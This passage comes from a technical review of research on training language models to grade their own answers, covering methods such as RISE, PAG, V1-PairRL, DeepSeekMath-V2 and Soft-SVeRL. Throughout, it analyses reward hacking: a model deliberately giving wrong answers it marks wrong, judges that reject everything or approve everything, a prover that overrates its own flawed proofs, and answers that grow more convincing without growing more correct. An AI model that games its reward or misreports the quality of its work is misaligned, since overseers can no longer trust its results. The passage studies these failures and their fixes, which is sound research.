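The details suggest a more mundane explanation for at least part of the fall. The worst score, 27.5%, came on a test of following instructions, where the model got about 94% of the tasks right. *To Mix or To Merge* attributes low scores on this test to judges that approve a sound plan and miss a faulty result. But so few results were faulty that excessive leniency can't explain a score of 27.5%. The model must have rejected most of its own correct responses, or failed to give a verdict that the marking program could read. The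 decline also didn't extend to all judging. When the judge saw only the final output, the average score rose slightly, from 71.8 to 73.9.

### Mixed, staged and alternating training

If a model learns different things from judging and answering, training on both should beat training on either alone. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, each with 1,000 steps in total. Mixed training, which follows *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, rewards both tasks in the same update. Staged training trains the model on judging for 400 steps, then on answering for 600. Alternating training adds a period of judging after every few steps of answering, in which the model judges the answers it has just written.

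| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Mixed | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Staged | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating training did best at two of the three sizes. Chen and colleagues compare the combined schedules with answer-only training, which makes the schedules look better than a comparison with verdict-only training would. In the 3B model, no combined schedule beat verdict-only training. In the 1.5B model, switching to answers after 400 steps did no better than continuing with verdicts. Most of the differences are about a point, and each figure appears to come from a single training run, so the ranking could easily change if someone repeated the experiment.

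Duo and colleagues found a much larger benefit from combining the two. Training on verdicts and then answers reached 79.8% in mathematics, nearly four points above either kind of training alone, in the same 250 steps as the answer-only run. It also shortened solutions by more than a third, which neither kind had done alone. Mixing the two jobs in the first stage worked equally well for mathematics but scored three points lower in other subjects. If the practice explanation is right, a stage of judging is largely another form of solving practice, so it is not obvious why the order should matter so much. Judging the same problems from a different prompt may give the later answer training a more varied set of solutions to select from. Counting the distinct approaches the model tries at the start of the second stage could test this.

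## Rewarding one model for both jobs with an answer key

Researchers who train one model on answers and verdicts together, whether mixed or in alternation as Chen and colleagues did, must decide which reward applies to which words. If the model writes an answer and then a verdict on it, a reward for the whole output can reinforce a wrong answer just because the verdict was right. Several research groups had this problem. Some also measured how much judging improved while answering stayed level, the most important comparison here.

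### One point either way

In *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained models that read both images and text. Each model wrote an answer, then a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers found that when they added the rewards for answering and judging together, the model learned to give an obviously wrong answer with a very low score, which earned the reward for judging.

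A simplified case with right-or-wrong verdicts shows why this pays. Suppose that an honest attempt has a 30% chance of being right and a 60% chance of getting a correct verdict, and that each success is worth one point:

honest attempt = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9

deliberate error, marked wrong = 0 + 1 = 1.0

Poor verdicts can also remove the incentive to answer correctly. If the model will mark its answer wrong whether or not it is right, it earns one point in both cases, because a right answer earns the point for the answer and a wrong one earns the point for the verdict. The reward favours right answers only if the model can recognise enough of them.

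### Separate advantages and token masks

To fix this, Qiu and colleagues keep the two rewards separate, computing one advantage from the answer rewards in a group of outputs and another from the verdict rewards. They then use token masks (lists of zeros and ones) to apply the first advantage only to the reasoning and the answer, and the second only to the score.

A group might contain one deliberate error with a low score among honest attempts like the one above. With summed rewards, the deliberate error earns 1.0 against an average of about 0.9, so its advantage is about 0.1 and all its tokens become more likely, including the wrong answer. With separate advantages, the wrong answer earns 0 against an average of about 0.3, so its tokens become less likely, while the low score still gets credit for being accurate.

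The masks decide which tokens get credit, but both jobs still update the same weights.

Qiu and colleagues also had to change how they rewarded the scores. At first, a score earned a reward if it fell on the correct side of a fixed threshold. As the model improved, most of its answers were right, and within 17 training steps it gave nearly every answer a score of 1. With no differences left between the scores, the model had nothing more to learn from them. The new reward is based on ranking, and compares each right answer with the wrong ones in its group of eight, and each wrong answer with the right ones. The reward is the share of these comparisons in which the right answer has the higher score.

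This ranking reward limits the strategy of answering wrongly on purpose, because a wrong answer gets no reward unless another answer in its group is right. That may be why the summed version did less damage in the published comparison than the description of the failure suggests. The table shows single-attempt accuracy and the probability that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

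| Task | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, separate | Ranking, summed | Ranking, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 62.2% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 0.504 | 0.522 |
| Finding a described object | 71.1% | 70.4% | 71.7% | 0.641 | 0.672 |
| Operating a phone | 71.0% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 0.542 | 0.727 |

The untrained models scored 57.9%, 68.4% and 61.3%, so even training with summed rewards improved their answers. Separating the advantages changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. It greatly improved the ranking of phone actions, but in mathematics the ranking stayed close to chance.

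A further test on the phone task nearly isolates judging. The untrained model proposed eight actions for each step, and different models chose among them. The untrained model chose the right action 54.3% of the time, the model trained only on answers 61.0%, and the model trained on both jobs 64.7%. The two trained models were equally good at the task itself, so the 3.7-point gap between them reflects better judging. Training on answers alone improved solving and also raised judging accuracy by 6.7 points.

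In mathematics, by contrast, all three judges did about equally well, at 56% to 57%, when the candidates came from the untrained model. The jointly trained judge was better only on its own model's answers, with 65.0% against 62.3% for the other two. It may have learned signs of error specific to its own writing, which would be useful for filtering its output but is a narrower skill than checking mathematics.

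### RISE: answers and verdicts as separate outputs

A simpler way to keep the rewards apart is to have the model write its answer and its verdict in two separate outputs. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RISE. At each step, the model answers a batch of problems, and a rule scores every solution: 1 if the final answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong, and −1 if it is not in the required box. RISE then builds new prompts from some of these solutions. Each prompt explains the scoring rule and asks the model to criticise the solution and predict its score. The prediction earns the full reward if it matches the rule's score, so the same answer key labels both jobs.

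Answers and verdicts go into the same update, but verdict rewards don't apply to answer tokens. A deliberate error scores −0.5, like any other wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models both to solve problems and to judge answers, using about 8,500 competition problems, and compared them with copies trained only to solve. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, joint training raised the share of correct verdicts from 26.8% to 74.5% in the 1.5B model, from 35.8% to 74.3% in the 3B model and from 46.6% to 69.2% in the 7B model. Solving improved by only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

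These verdict figures can mislead, because each model judged its own answers and most of the answers to hard problems were wrong. On the 2024 AIME, the jointly trained 1.5B model solved 2.9% of the problems and judged 85.0% of its answers correctly. A judge that rejected every answer could have been correct on up to 97% of them. Over all five sets, such a judge could have reached about 76%, slightly above the trained model.

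MATH500 is a better test because the models solve more than half of it.

| Model | Solved, answers only | Verdicts correct, answers only | Solved, both jobs | Verdicts correct, both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.3% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 75.9% |
| 3 billion | 64.2% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| 7 billion | 74.5% | 75.9% | 74.8% | 83.8% |

In the models trained only on answers, the share of correct verdicts is almost the same as the share of problems solved, which is the score a judge would get by accepting every answer. Their judging scores rise with model size only because larger models produce more right answers to accept. The rise in self-judging scores in *To Mix or To Merge* may have the same cause.

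At all three model sizes, joint training raised the share of correct verdicts by 8 to 22 points and changed solving by less than one point. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of verdicts in each update, judging kept improving, while solving rose and fell without a clear trend.

This is only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be evidence that a copy trained only on verdicts, from the same starting point, judges better and solves worse than the answer-only copy.

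The answer-only models may already have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but with a very low threshold for acceptance. Training on verdicts could then have raised the threshold without improving the models' judgment. The phone task is less open to this objection, because choosing the best of eight actions depends on how the model ranks them, not on a threshold. For RISE, voting results provide some evidence on this question. Weighting the votes among four of the 7B model's answers by its own verdicts gave accuracy 1.9 points higher than a plain majority vote, but the gain for the 3B model was only 0.2 points.

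### Learning to judge the current model

The improvement in judging depended on where the practice answers came from. In another version of RISE, the model practiced judging answers collected in advance from the finished answer-only model, instead of answers it produced during training. This version solved problems about as well as the original but was much worse at judging its own answers. Both versions trained on the same number of verdicts, so general practice at judging cannot fully explain the improvement.

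*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* addresses the same concern. It argues that general-purpose judges add little to a model trained for a specific kind of reasoning, because that model's solutions differ from the ones the judges were trained on. Its method trains the model on both jobs in a single process, using a buffer of answers that is kept up to date with the current policy. It also adjusts the verdict reward during training to keep the two jobs stable.

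*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* tests the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5B reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. It reports that training improved the models' answers, and that the trained models judged those answers more accurately than GPT-4o did. The comparison with GPT-4o shows that the training worked, but comparing each model with a copy that has the same solving accuracy and no verdict training would better test whether solving and judging are separate abilities.

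Liu and colleagues also looked for effects on spontaneous checking. The two larger RISE models used words such as "verify" and "recheck" in about one percentage point more of their solutions than their answer-only counterparts did. Among solutions containing such words, the 7B model's accuracy was 6.5 points higher. One example asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The answer-only model proposed 222 and checked that it was divisible by 2 and 3, but forgot to check 5. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked that it was divisible by 10 and 3. The second check is better, but the model made it after finding the right answer, so the example doesn't show a check correcting a mistake.

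### PAG: when rejecting an answer buys another attempt

Verdicts can also go wrong when they determine what the model does next. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a problem, judge the answer, and try again only if the verdict was "wrong". They used the answer key to give each attempt and verdict a reward of 1 or 0.

In standard reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. If a verdict gets credit for the second attempt as well as for its own accuracy, rejecting an answer becomes profitable. Suppose that the judge believes the first answer has a chance q of being right, and that a second attempt would have the same chance. Leaving aside a bonus that the method pays for corrections, the expected rewards are

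accept = q

reject = (1 − q) + q = 1

A judge that is 90% sure the answer is right would earn 0.9 by accepting it and 1.0 by rejecting it. When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards count towards earlier outputs, the model did learn to call every answer wrong.

To solve this, they reward each output only for its own result. They also normalise the advantages for answers and verdicts separately, so that a change in the spread of one kind of reward does not affect the other. Separate normalisation mattered much less. Combined with the bonus for corrections, it raised the 1.5B model's final accuracy on MATH500 from 64.7% to 65.2%, but neither change helped alone.

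The gains in solving were modest. On the first attempt at MATH500, the 1.5B model scored 53.2% before training, 61.6% after training on single answers and 62.2% after PAG. In the same three conditions, Llama3-8B scored 28.7%, 32.4% and 35.1%, and the 7B Qwen model averaged 32.7%, 34.7% and 36.3% on four sets of mathematics problems. Second attempts added 1.6 to 3 points.

The reported gains in judging are much larger. On MATH500, the 1.5B model judged 30.3% of its answers correctly before training and 81.7% after, while the 7B model rose from 47.5% to 90.7%. But the starting scores are too low to be a fair measure of judgment. The untrained 1.5B model recognised 52.9% of its right answers and only 4.4% of its wrong ones. If all its verdicts were readable, it must have accepted wrong answers more often (95.6%) than right ones (52.9%). A simpler explanation is that the marking program couldn't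 read a verdict in many replies, so part of the improvement is probably in formatting.

After training, the 1.5B model accepted 91.2% of its right answers and at most 34.2% of its wrong ones. Combined with its first-attempt accuracy, these rates imply that about 81% of the answers it accepted were right, a verifier gain of about 19 points. Second attempts raised accuracy by only 3 points, however, because a model can detect a wrong answer and still fail to correct it.

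The trained models also improved at judging solutions they had not written. On a fixed set of mathematics solutions from a public benchmark, the 1.5B model's score rose from 23.9 to 78.5 and the 7B model's from 37.8 to 86.6. However, Jiang and colleagues do not give verdict scores for the copies trained on single answers. The closest comparison is with models trained using SCoRe, an earlier method in which the model answers every problem twice without giving a verdict. The 7B SCoRe model solved nearly as many MATH500 problems as the 7B PAG model, but gave correct verdicts on only 62.5% of its answers, compared with 90.7% for the PAG model. This suggests that judging improved separately from problem-solving, but the SCoRe model's verdicts show the same signs of unreadable replies.

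### V1-PairRL: judging two programs side by side

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model judge its solutions two at a time. They argue that a model has no stable scale for scoring solutions individually. In one example, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 programs the maximum score of 10, although only 4 were correct. When it compared the programs in pairs, the same model ranked a correct one first.

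Their training method, V1-PairRL, rewards a model for writing correct programs and for scoring pairs of them. The answer key is a set of tests that each program must pass. The model gives both programs in a pair a score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to a number v between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, each score earns

1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise

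and the reward for the pair is the average of the two.

The cut-off at 0.2 is meant to stop the model from giving everything a middling score. Singh and colleagues call such scores a safe bet, since a score of 0.5 always earns half a point without the cut-off. A middling score avoids very bad results, but on average it never earns more than committing to the likelier verdict. For example, a judge that is 70% sure a program is correct would average 0.7 by scoring it 1. But a judge that can't yet tell the programs apart can easily fall into the habit of giving middling scores, and the cut-off removes the reward for doing so.

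The second safeguard is to use only pairs with at least one correct program. Singh and colleagues warn that if the model practises on pairs of incorrect programs, it may start to write empty or trivially wrong ones, because these are easy to judge. The danger resembles the one in the vision models, but it is less clear how it would arise here. The programs and the scores are separate outputs with separate rewards, so a program gets no extra reward for being easy to judge. Any drift towards empty programs would have to come indirectly, through the shared weights.

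Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 24,000 coding problems, with the same number of outputs per problem in every condition. For each problem, the answer-only copy wrote eight programs, while the jointly trained copy wrote four programs and four judgments. Although the joint copy wrote half as many programs during training, its single-attempt accuracy was 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests.

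This is stronger evidence than RISE or PAG provides that practice at judging helps solving, although the model could have practised solving while reasoning about the pairs. It is weaker evidence that the two abilities are separate, because both improved together. When each copy chose among 16 of its own programs by pairwise comparison, the jointly trained copy led by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench, but it already led by nearly 3 points before any selection. The kind of judging practice made a larger difference on the older LiveCodeBench version, where the model trained on pairs reached 53.9% after selection, against 47.4% for one trained to score programs one at a time. As with RISE, judging practice worked less well when it used answers collected in advance from the starting model.

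### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading proofs and checking the grader

An answer key is easy to apply when a problem has a numerical answer, but a proof has no such answer to check, and a model can reach a true conclusion by faulty steps. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore began by training a grader to use in place of the key.

They collected about 17,500 competition problems that call for proofs, had a DeepSeek model write candidate proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. A score of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 means fatally flawed. The grader reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds, and predicts the score s. For a predicted score s′, it earns

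1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its reply has the required format.

This reward does not depend on whether the faults the grader reports are real. A grader can give a bad proof the right score of 0 while criticizing a sound step. To prevent this, mathematicians also rated a set of the grader's criticisms, and Shao and colleagues used these ratings to train a second grader that judges criticisms. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same.

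The second grader's ratings were part of the reward, so some of that rise may come from learning what that grader rates highly. If the criticisms really did improve, though, a model can get better at explaining what is wrong with a proof without getting better at telling whether something is wrong. Judging may itself combine finding a fault, which is a kind of generation, with confirming it, which is a kind of verification. Shao and colleagues report that confirming faults is easier than finding them, and they use this to label new proofs automatically. They grade each proof many times and count a reported fault only if a majority of further checks confirm it. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure entirely replaced labeling by mathematicians.

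### A prover that overrates its proofs

The prover learns from the grader's scores. Shao and colleagues noticed that when they asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof correct even where the grader easily found flaws. The prover could still use the grader's criticisms to improve a proof.

In their training procedure, the prover starts as a copy of the grader's weights. If the prover they observed began this way, it had learned to grade strictly but failed to do so when assessing its own proofs. Training on proofs may have weakened that ability. The difference in format could also explain the failure, since the grader reads a finished proof in a new prompt, while the prover continues its own text. Testing the prover on its own finished proofs in the grader's prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

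To make the self-assessments more honest, Shao and colleagues changed the prover's reward to

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

The self-assessment score depends on how close the prover's predicted score is to the grader's, multiplied by the second grader's rating of the prover's criticisms. If those criticisms get full marks, the extreme cases are:

| Proof | Prover's verdict | Reward |
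|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.76 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 |

This is again a sum of two rewards with no masks, but the unequal weights remove most of the incentive to fail on purpose. A proof that the prover marks wrong earns 0.76 if it is correct and 0.24 if it isn't, so the reward always favours correct proofs. The honest attempt from the start of this section, with a 30% chance of success and a 60% chance of a correct verdict, would earn about 0.37, compared with 0.24 for a deliberate error. If verdicts were still only 60% reliable, the deliberate error would earn more on problems with less than about a 13% chance of success, so very hard problems could still cause trouble unless the model learns to recognise its failures.

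The final model acts as both prover and grader. In the mode that uses the most compute, it starts with 64 proofs of a problem, grades each one 64 times, and writes new proofs in response to the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds. With this procedure, it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians checked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own grades.

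The evidence that the self-assessments became more accurate is less independent. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 Olympiad, the proofs that the model rated highest out of 32 attempts scored well above its average proof. But the final grader assigned those scores, and earlier versions of that grader had supplied the training rewards. Shao and colleagues also report that when the model failed to solve a competition problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof, a clear change from the earlier prover's overconfidence. However, they don't report how often either prover overrated its work, and the later one was also better at writing proofs, so it is unclear how much its judging improved apart from its proof writing.

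The same question applies to LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, whose training also included a self-verification phase.

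## When the model's own verdict is its reward

An answer key works for sums and for programs with tests, but many requests have no single right answer. For example, countless replies could give three bullet points about Paris without using the word "travel". The simplest substitute for a key is to have the model mark its own replies and train on the marks. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Soft-SVeRL*, and the model became much worse at following instructions. The failure shows how closely answering and judging depend on each other in such training, where any change in how the model judges replies changes which replies it learns to give.

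### Marks from a checklist

Dash and colleagues split each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions written in advance by another model, DeepSeek-R1. A judge reads the request, the reply and one question at a time. In the simplest version, the reward is the share of questions it answers "yes". Three bullet points about Paris that include the forbidden word earn 2/3 instead of zero. The model can therefore learn from replies that are only partly right, but it also gets some reward for incomplete ones. Averaging also cancels some of the judge's mistakes. If its mistakes on K questions are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict.

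Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's Command R7B on about 56,000 requests with constraints such as length, format and keywords. A simple program can check these constraints. They used one to measure progress on IFEval, a test of 541 similar requests, but did not use it to compute the reward. The model scored 73.9% on IFEval before this training.

### Two ways to raise one number

An outside judge does not change during training, so the model can earn more only by writing replies that the judge already favours. A model that judges itself can also earn more by becoming a more lenient judge. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that better answers and more lenient judging can raise the reward by the same amount. The judge from the earlier examples gives right-or-wrong verdicts and accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. If 60% of answers are right, the average reward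 is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The reward rises to 0.78 if either the share of right answers or the false acceptance rate rises by ten percentage points. A model that answers everything correctly but keeps its old standards earns only 0.90, while a model that approves everything earns 1.00, whatever it writes.

Dash and colleagues call this problem gradient coupling. The same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts, so an update can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the verdicts laxer, and the objective doesn't favour one over the other. Dash and colleagues add that a model may overrate the replies it produces most easily, which is consistent with the bias towards familiar answers among the 37 models.

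It is less clear how training makes the judge more lenient. If GRPO reinforces only the replies, the judge can become more lenient only as a side effect of changes in the shared weights, and no training signal corrects it. If GRPO also reinforces the verdicts with the reward they produce, it favours leniency directly. Dash and colleagues say their unprotected run optimised the two roles jointly on the judge's own reward, which could describe either setup.

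In that run, accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the measured reward improved. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to "always-yes collapse", in which the judge approves nearly every item whether or not the reply satisfies it. Both trends fit that description, but the paper does not report how often the judge approved items.

Under GRPO, a group of equal rewards produces no update, so approving every reply would not by itself make the replies worse. The model therefore probably lost most of the 19 points while the judge was still rejecting a few replies. GRPO can give those rejections a lot of weight. If seven replies score 1 and one scores 0, dividing by the standard deviation gives the rejected reply an advantage of −2.6 and each of the others only +0.4. If the few remaining rejections are nearly arbitrary, training pushes the model hard in arbitrary directions.

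### The same judge with frozen weights

In a separate experiment, Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. After 200 training steps, the model scored 73.83%, almost the same as before training. With the same checklists and number of steps, it reached 82.41% when the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 84.00% with the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

The frozen judge could not become more lenient, so this run more likely gained nothing because the starting model was poor at telling better replies from worse ones. The unprotected run began with an equally skilled judge but ended 19 points lower, probably because its judge grew more lenient during training. The two runs differ in length, however, so part of the loss may come from the extra 200 steps.

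The frozen judge might also have been too lenient from the start. A judge that ranks replies well but marks 95% of checklist items as met gives most replies full marks, which leaves little to learn from. Having the frozen judge choose the better of two replies would show whether it ranks poorly or has too low a threshold for passing an item.

Training does not seem to need a very skilled judge. When GPT-OSS-20B gave one overall verdict per reply, it accepted 48% of the replies that met every constraint and 34% of those that did not. Training on such verdicts still raised IFEval accuracy to 80.8% after 500 steps. The acceptance rates may understate the judge's skill, because it can object to content that the checking program ignores, such as a political novel in a list of science fiction. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), which turns a judge's verdicts into a denser reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned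 nearly as much from its own verdicts as from those of much larger judges.

Even a frozen judge can accept more wrong answers as training goes on, because the answers change. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it with DPO to prefer the accepted ones. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were correct, as before. Zhou then showed the answers from before and after training to a judge with the original weights. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. This judge had not changed, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. The reward in Dash and colleagues' frozen run could likewise have risen without the replies getting better.

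When the judge had to write its own answer before using the candidate answer, its false acceptance rate fell to about 1%, from 72% with a prompt that only told it to recompute the result. But this improvement came from solving the problems. The model solved 93% of them when it worked them out as a judge, while the answers it was judging had been written in a format that suppressed reasoning. The result is poor evidence of a separate skill at checking, because Zhou had restored an ability that the format had held back.

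Self-reward can also succeed when checking is easy. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 models trained on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. Checking an expression takes only a calculation, without the search needed to find one. The model's verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, then recovered, and the share of correct answers kept rising. The training used none of the safeguards that Dash and colleagues found necessary, so shared weights do not make collapse inevitable. For the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, success depended on the judging prompt, and it learned with only one of the two tried. Its instruction-trained version learned with both and improved from just above 60% to over 80%.

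### Keeping the judge strict

Dash and colleagues add three stabilisers to keep the judge from becoming lenient. One is a set of labelled examples, each with a request, a reply, one checklist item and the known verdict. The model receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. This brings back an answer key, but only for verdicts, not for the replies the model is learning to write.

Replayed examples come from the model's current replies. The judge votes several times on each item. Items with at least 75% "yes" votes enter the training set as satisfied, those with at most 37.5% enter as unsatisfied, and the rest are left out. Replay lets the judge practise on the model's current mistakes, but because the judge supplies the labels, replay cannot correct an error that the judge makes in nearly every vote.

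The last stabiliser is a penalty on approvals in replies that failed some part of the checklist. It directly opposes the drift towards "yes", but it is a blunt tool. By the stated rule, a reply that meets four of its five requirements counts as a failure, so the penalty also discourages the four correct approvals. That may be why a heavier penalty gave a worse result:

| Training | IFEval accuracy at 100 steps |
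|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.89% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.77% |
| Labelled examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.56% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 3 votes | 76.27% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, 8 votes | 77.02% |

Extra votes probably help by making the 75% rule less erratic. With three votes, an item passes only if all three are "yes", but with eight it needs six. Suppose the judge votes "yes" 90% of the time on a satisfied item and 50% of the time on an unsatisfied one. Going from three votes to eight raises the satisfied item's chance of passing from 73% to 96%, but the unsatisfied item's chance only from 13% to 14%.

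The differences in the table are small, and no run completely removes the labelled examples or the penalty, so the comparison ranks versions of the method without showing which component prevents the collapse. Every version also stops at step 100, whereas the unprotected run had 400 steps in which to collapse. Dash and colleagues do not report how accurate the stabilised judges were, so the three-point gain could come from a more accurate judge, a stricter one, or practice at judging that improved the replies directly.

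With outside judges, the model reached 84.20% and 85.00%, seven or eight points higher than when it judged itself, but those runs lasted 500 steps, five times as long. Even the outside judges' results at 200 steps come from twice as much training as the self-judged model had. We would need runs of equal length to measure how much a model loses by judging itself.

### Rewarding the most common answer

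When problems have short final answers, a model can reward itself without a judging prompt by solving each problem many times and comparing the answers. Shafayat and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, treated the most common final answer as correct, and rewarded every solution that reached it.

On a set of about 17,400 competition problems, this worked well at first. Accuracy on three other problem sets rose about as fast as it did with an answer key. It roughly doubled by its peak, after 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This strategy maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

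Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the collapse in two stages. In the simplest case, a problem has two possible answers and the model samples three solutions. If the model gives one of the answers with probability p, the average push towards that answer is proportional to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The push is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Training therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers, so a model that gets a problem right 60% of the time moves towards 100%, and one that gets it right 40% of the time moves towards zero.

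This explains how wrong answers become entrenched, but not why one answer takes over every problem. Ding attributes the takeover to shared weights. A parameter that affects only one of N problems receives 1/N of the training signal, while a parameter that moves all the answers the same way, such as toward a certain number, receives the signal from all N. With more problems, each settles on its own answer more slowly, which leaves more time for the shared preference to grow. He et al. had found this pattern in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which stayed stable over 600 steps with 32 or 128 training problems but not with 512 or more. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small transformer, the collapse disappeared, and it returned when the direction was restored.

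But a small training set does not protect against wrong majorities. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5B Qwen model trained on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. Nearly all the majority answers were wrong. The model learned to give them almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), masking the wrong labels made training stable. This suggests that the wrong labels caused the instability, but identifying them requires an answer key.

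Shafayat and colleagues avoided the collapse without an answer key by taking all the majority answers from the starting model and never updating them. The trained model did about as well as the original method at its peak. So fixed labels from the starting model helped here, unlike the frozen judge's verdicts on instructions. This is probably because the labels were more accurate, since a model's most common answer to a mathematics problem is right more often than its answers are on average.

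### CoVerRL: a judge that learns from the majority

Fixed labels cannot improve as the model does. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps updating the majority answers used as labels and trains the same model to catch the wrong ones. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with rewards from majority voting, about 95% of the rewards were correct at the start, although only about 70% of the majority answers were. The rewards can be more accurate than the labels because a wrong majority answer still gives the right reward, zero, to every other wrong answer. For example, if three of eight solutions share a wrong answer and the other five have different wrong answers, five of the eight rewards are correct. If all eight solutions share the same wrong answer, all eight rewards are wrong. As the model's answers became more uniform, reward accuracy fell to about 80%.

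In CoVerRL, the model writes 32 solutions to a problem and finds the majority answer. It then judges up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. Training skips the problem unless more than half of the verdicts are "correct". For the remaining problems, the majority answer also supplies labels for the judge. The model earns a reward for approving solutions that reach the majority answer and for rejecting a solution with the rarest answer. Training uses equal numbers of these two kinds of example. When the model rejects a solution, it writes revised ones, which earn a reward if they reach the majority answer.

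The table shows average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. The last column shows accuracy when the model can revise answers it rejects.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | CoVerRL, first answer | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
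| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

The judge became better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just stricter. During training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base went from rejecting about 22% of wrong solutions to rejecting nearly 50%, while its rejection rate for right solutions stayed at around 5%. A judge that had only raised its threshold would normally reject more right solutions too. All three models also improved by 10 to 11 points at judging a fixed public set of mathematics solutions. The labels came entirely from the model's own answers, so some skill at judging can come from the ability to answer.

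The judge remained weak on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, the trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base got 9.8% of the problems right and judged 48.9% of its answers correctly, while a judge that rejected every answer would have been right about 90% of the time.

The judge's verdicts helped little unless the judge was trained. When Pan and colleagues left the verdicts out of training but still used them to filter problems, first answers averaged 33.4% accuracy, compared with 33.1% from majority voting alone. The frozen run in *Soft-SVeRL* also showed almost no improvement from an untrained judge. With verdict training but no filtering, first answers averaged 34.6%, so practice at judging and revising may have improved the answers directly. The full method, which used both, averaged 36.9%, which suggests that the cleaner labels from filtering helped more.

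Training on verdicts can also make a judge fail in the opposite direction. When Pan and colleagues combined majority labels with PAG, in which a model judges its answer and tries again if it rejects it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to reject almost everything, right or wrong. Its accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. They attribute this to unbalanced examples, saying the judge learned mostly to recognise errors because the solutions that reached the majority answer were much alike, while the wrong ones varied widely. CoVerRL uses equal numbers of approvals and rejections to prevent this, but it also uses a different training algorithm, so comparing it with PAG does not isolate the effect of balance.

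## Shared weights compared with separate weights

Most of the methods described so far train one set of weights both to answer and to judge. Sharing weights also allowed the judge in *Soft-SVeRL* to grow lenient while the model learned to write replies. An alternative is to give each job its own weights, and comparing the two arrangements on the same task could show how the jobs are related. If answering and judging rely on the same ability, shared weights should do better because training on either job improves both, but if the jobs require conflicting changes to the weights, separate weights should do better.

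Developers can separate the weights for answering and judging by training two full copies of a model, or by freezing one model and adding an adapter for each role. Either way, both roles start from the same pretrained weights, so only what they learn afterwards is separate. Separation also tends to change how many weights each role can use and how many examples train those weights, which makes a fair comparison with shared weights difficult.

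### A judge that improves without a reward

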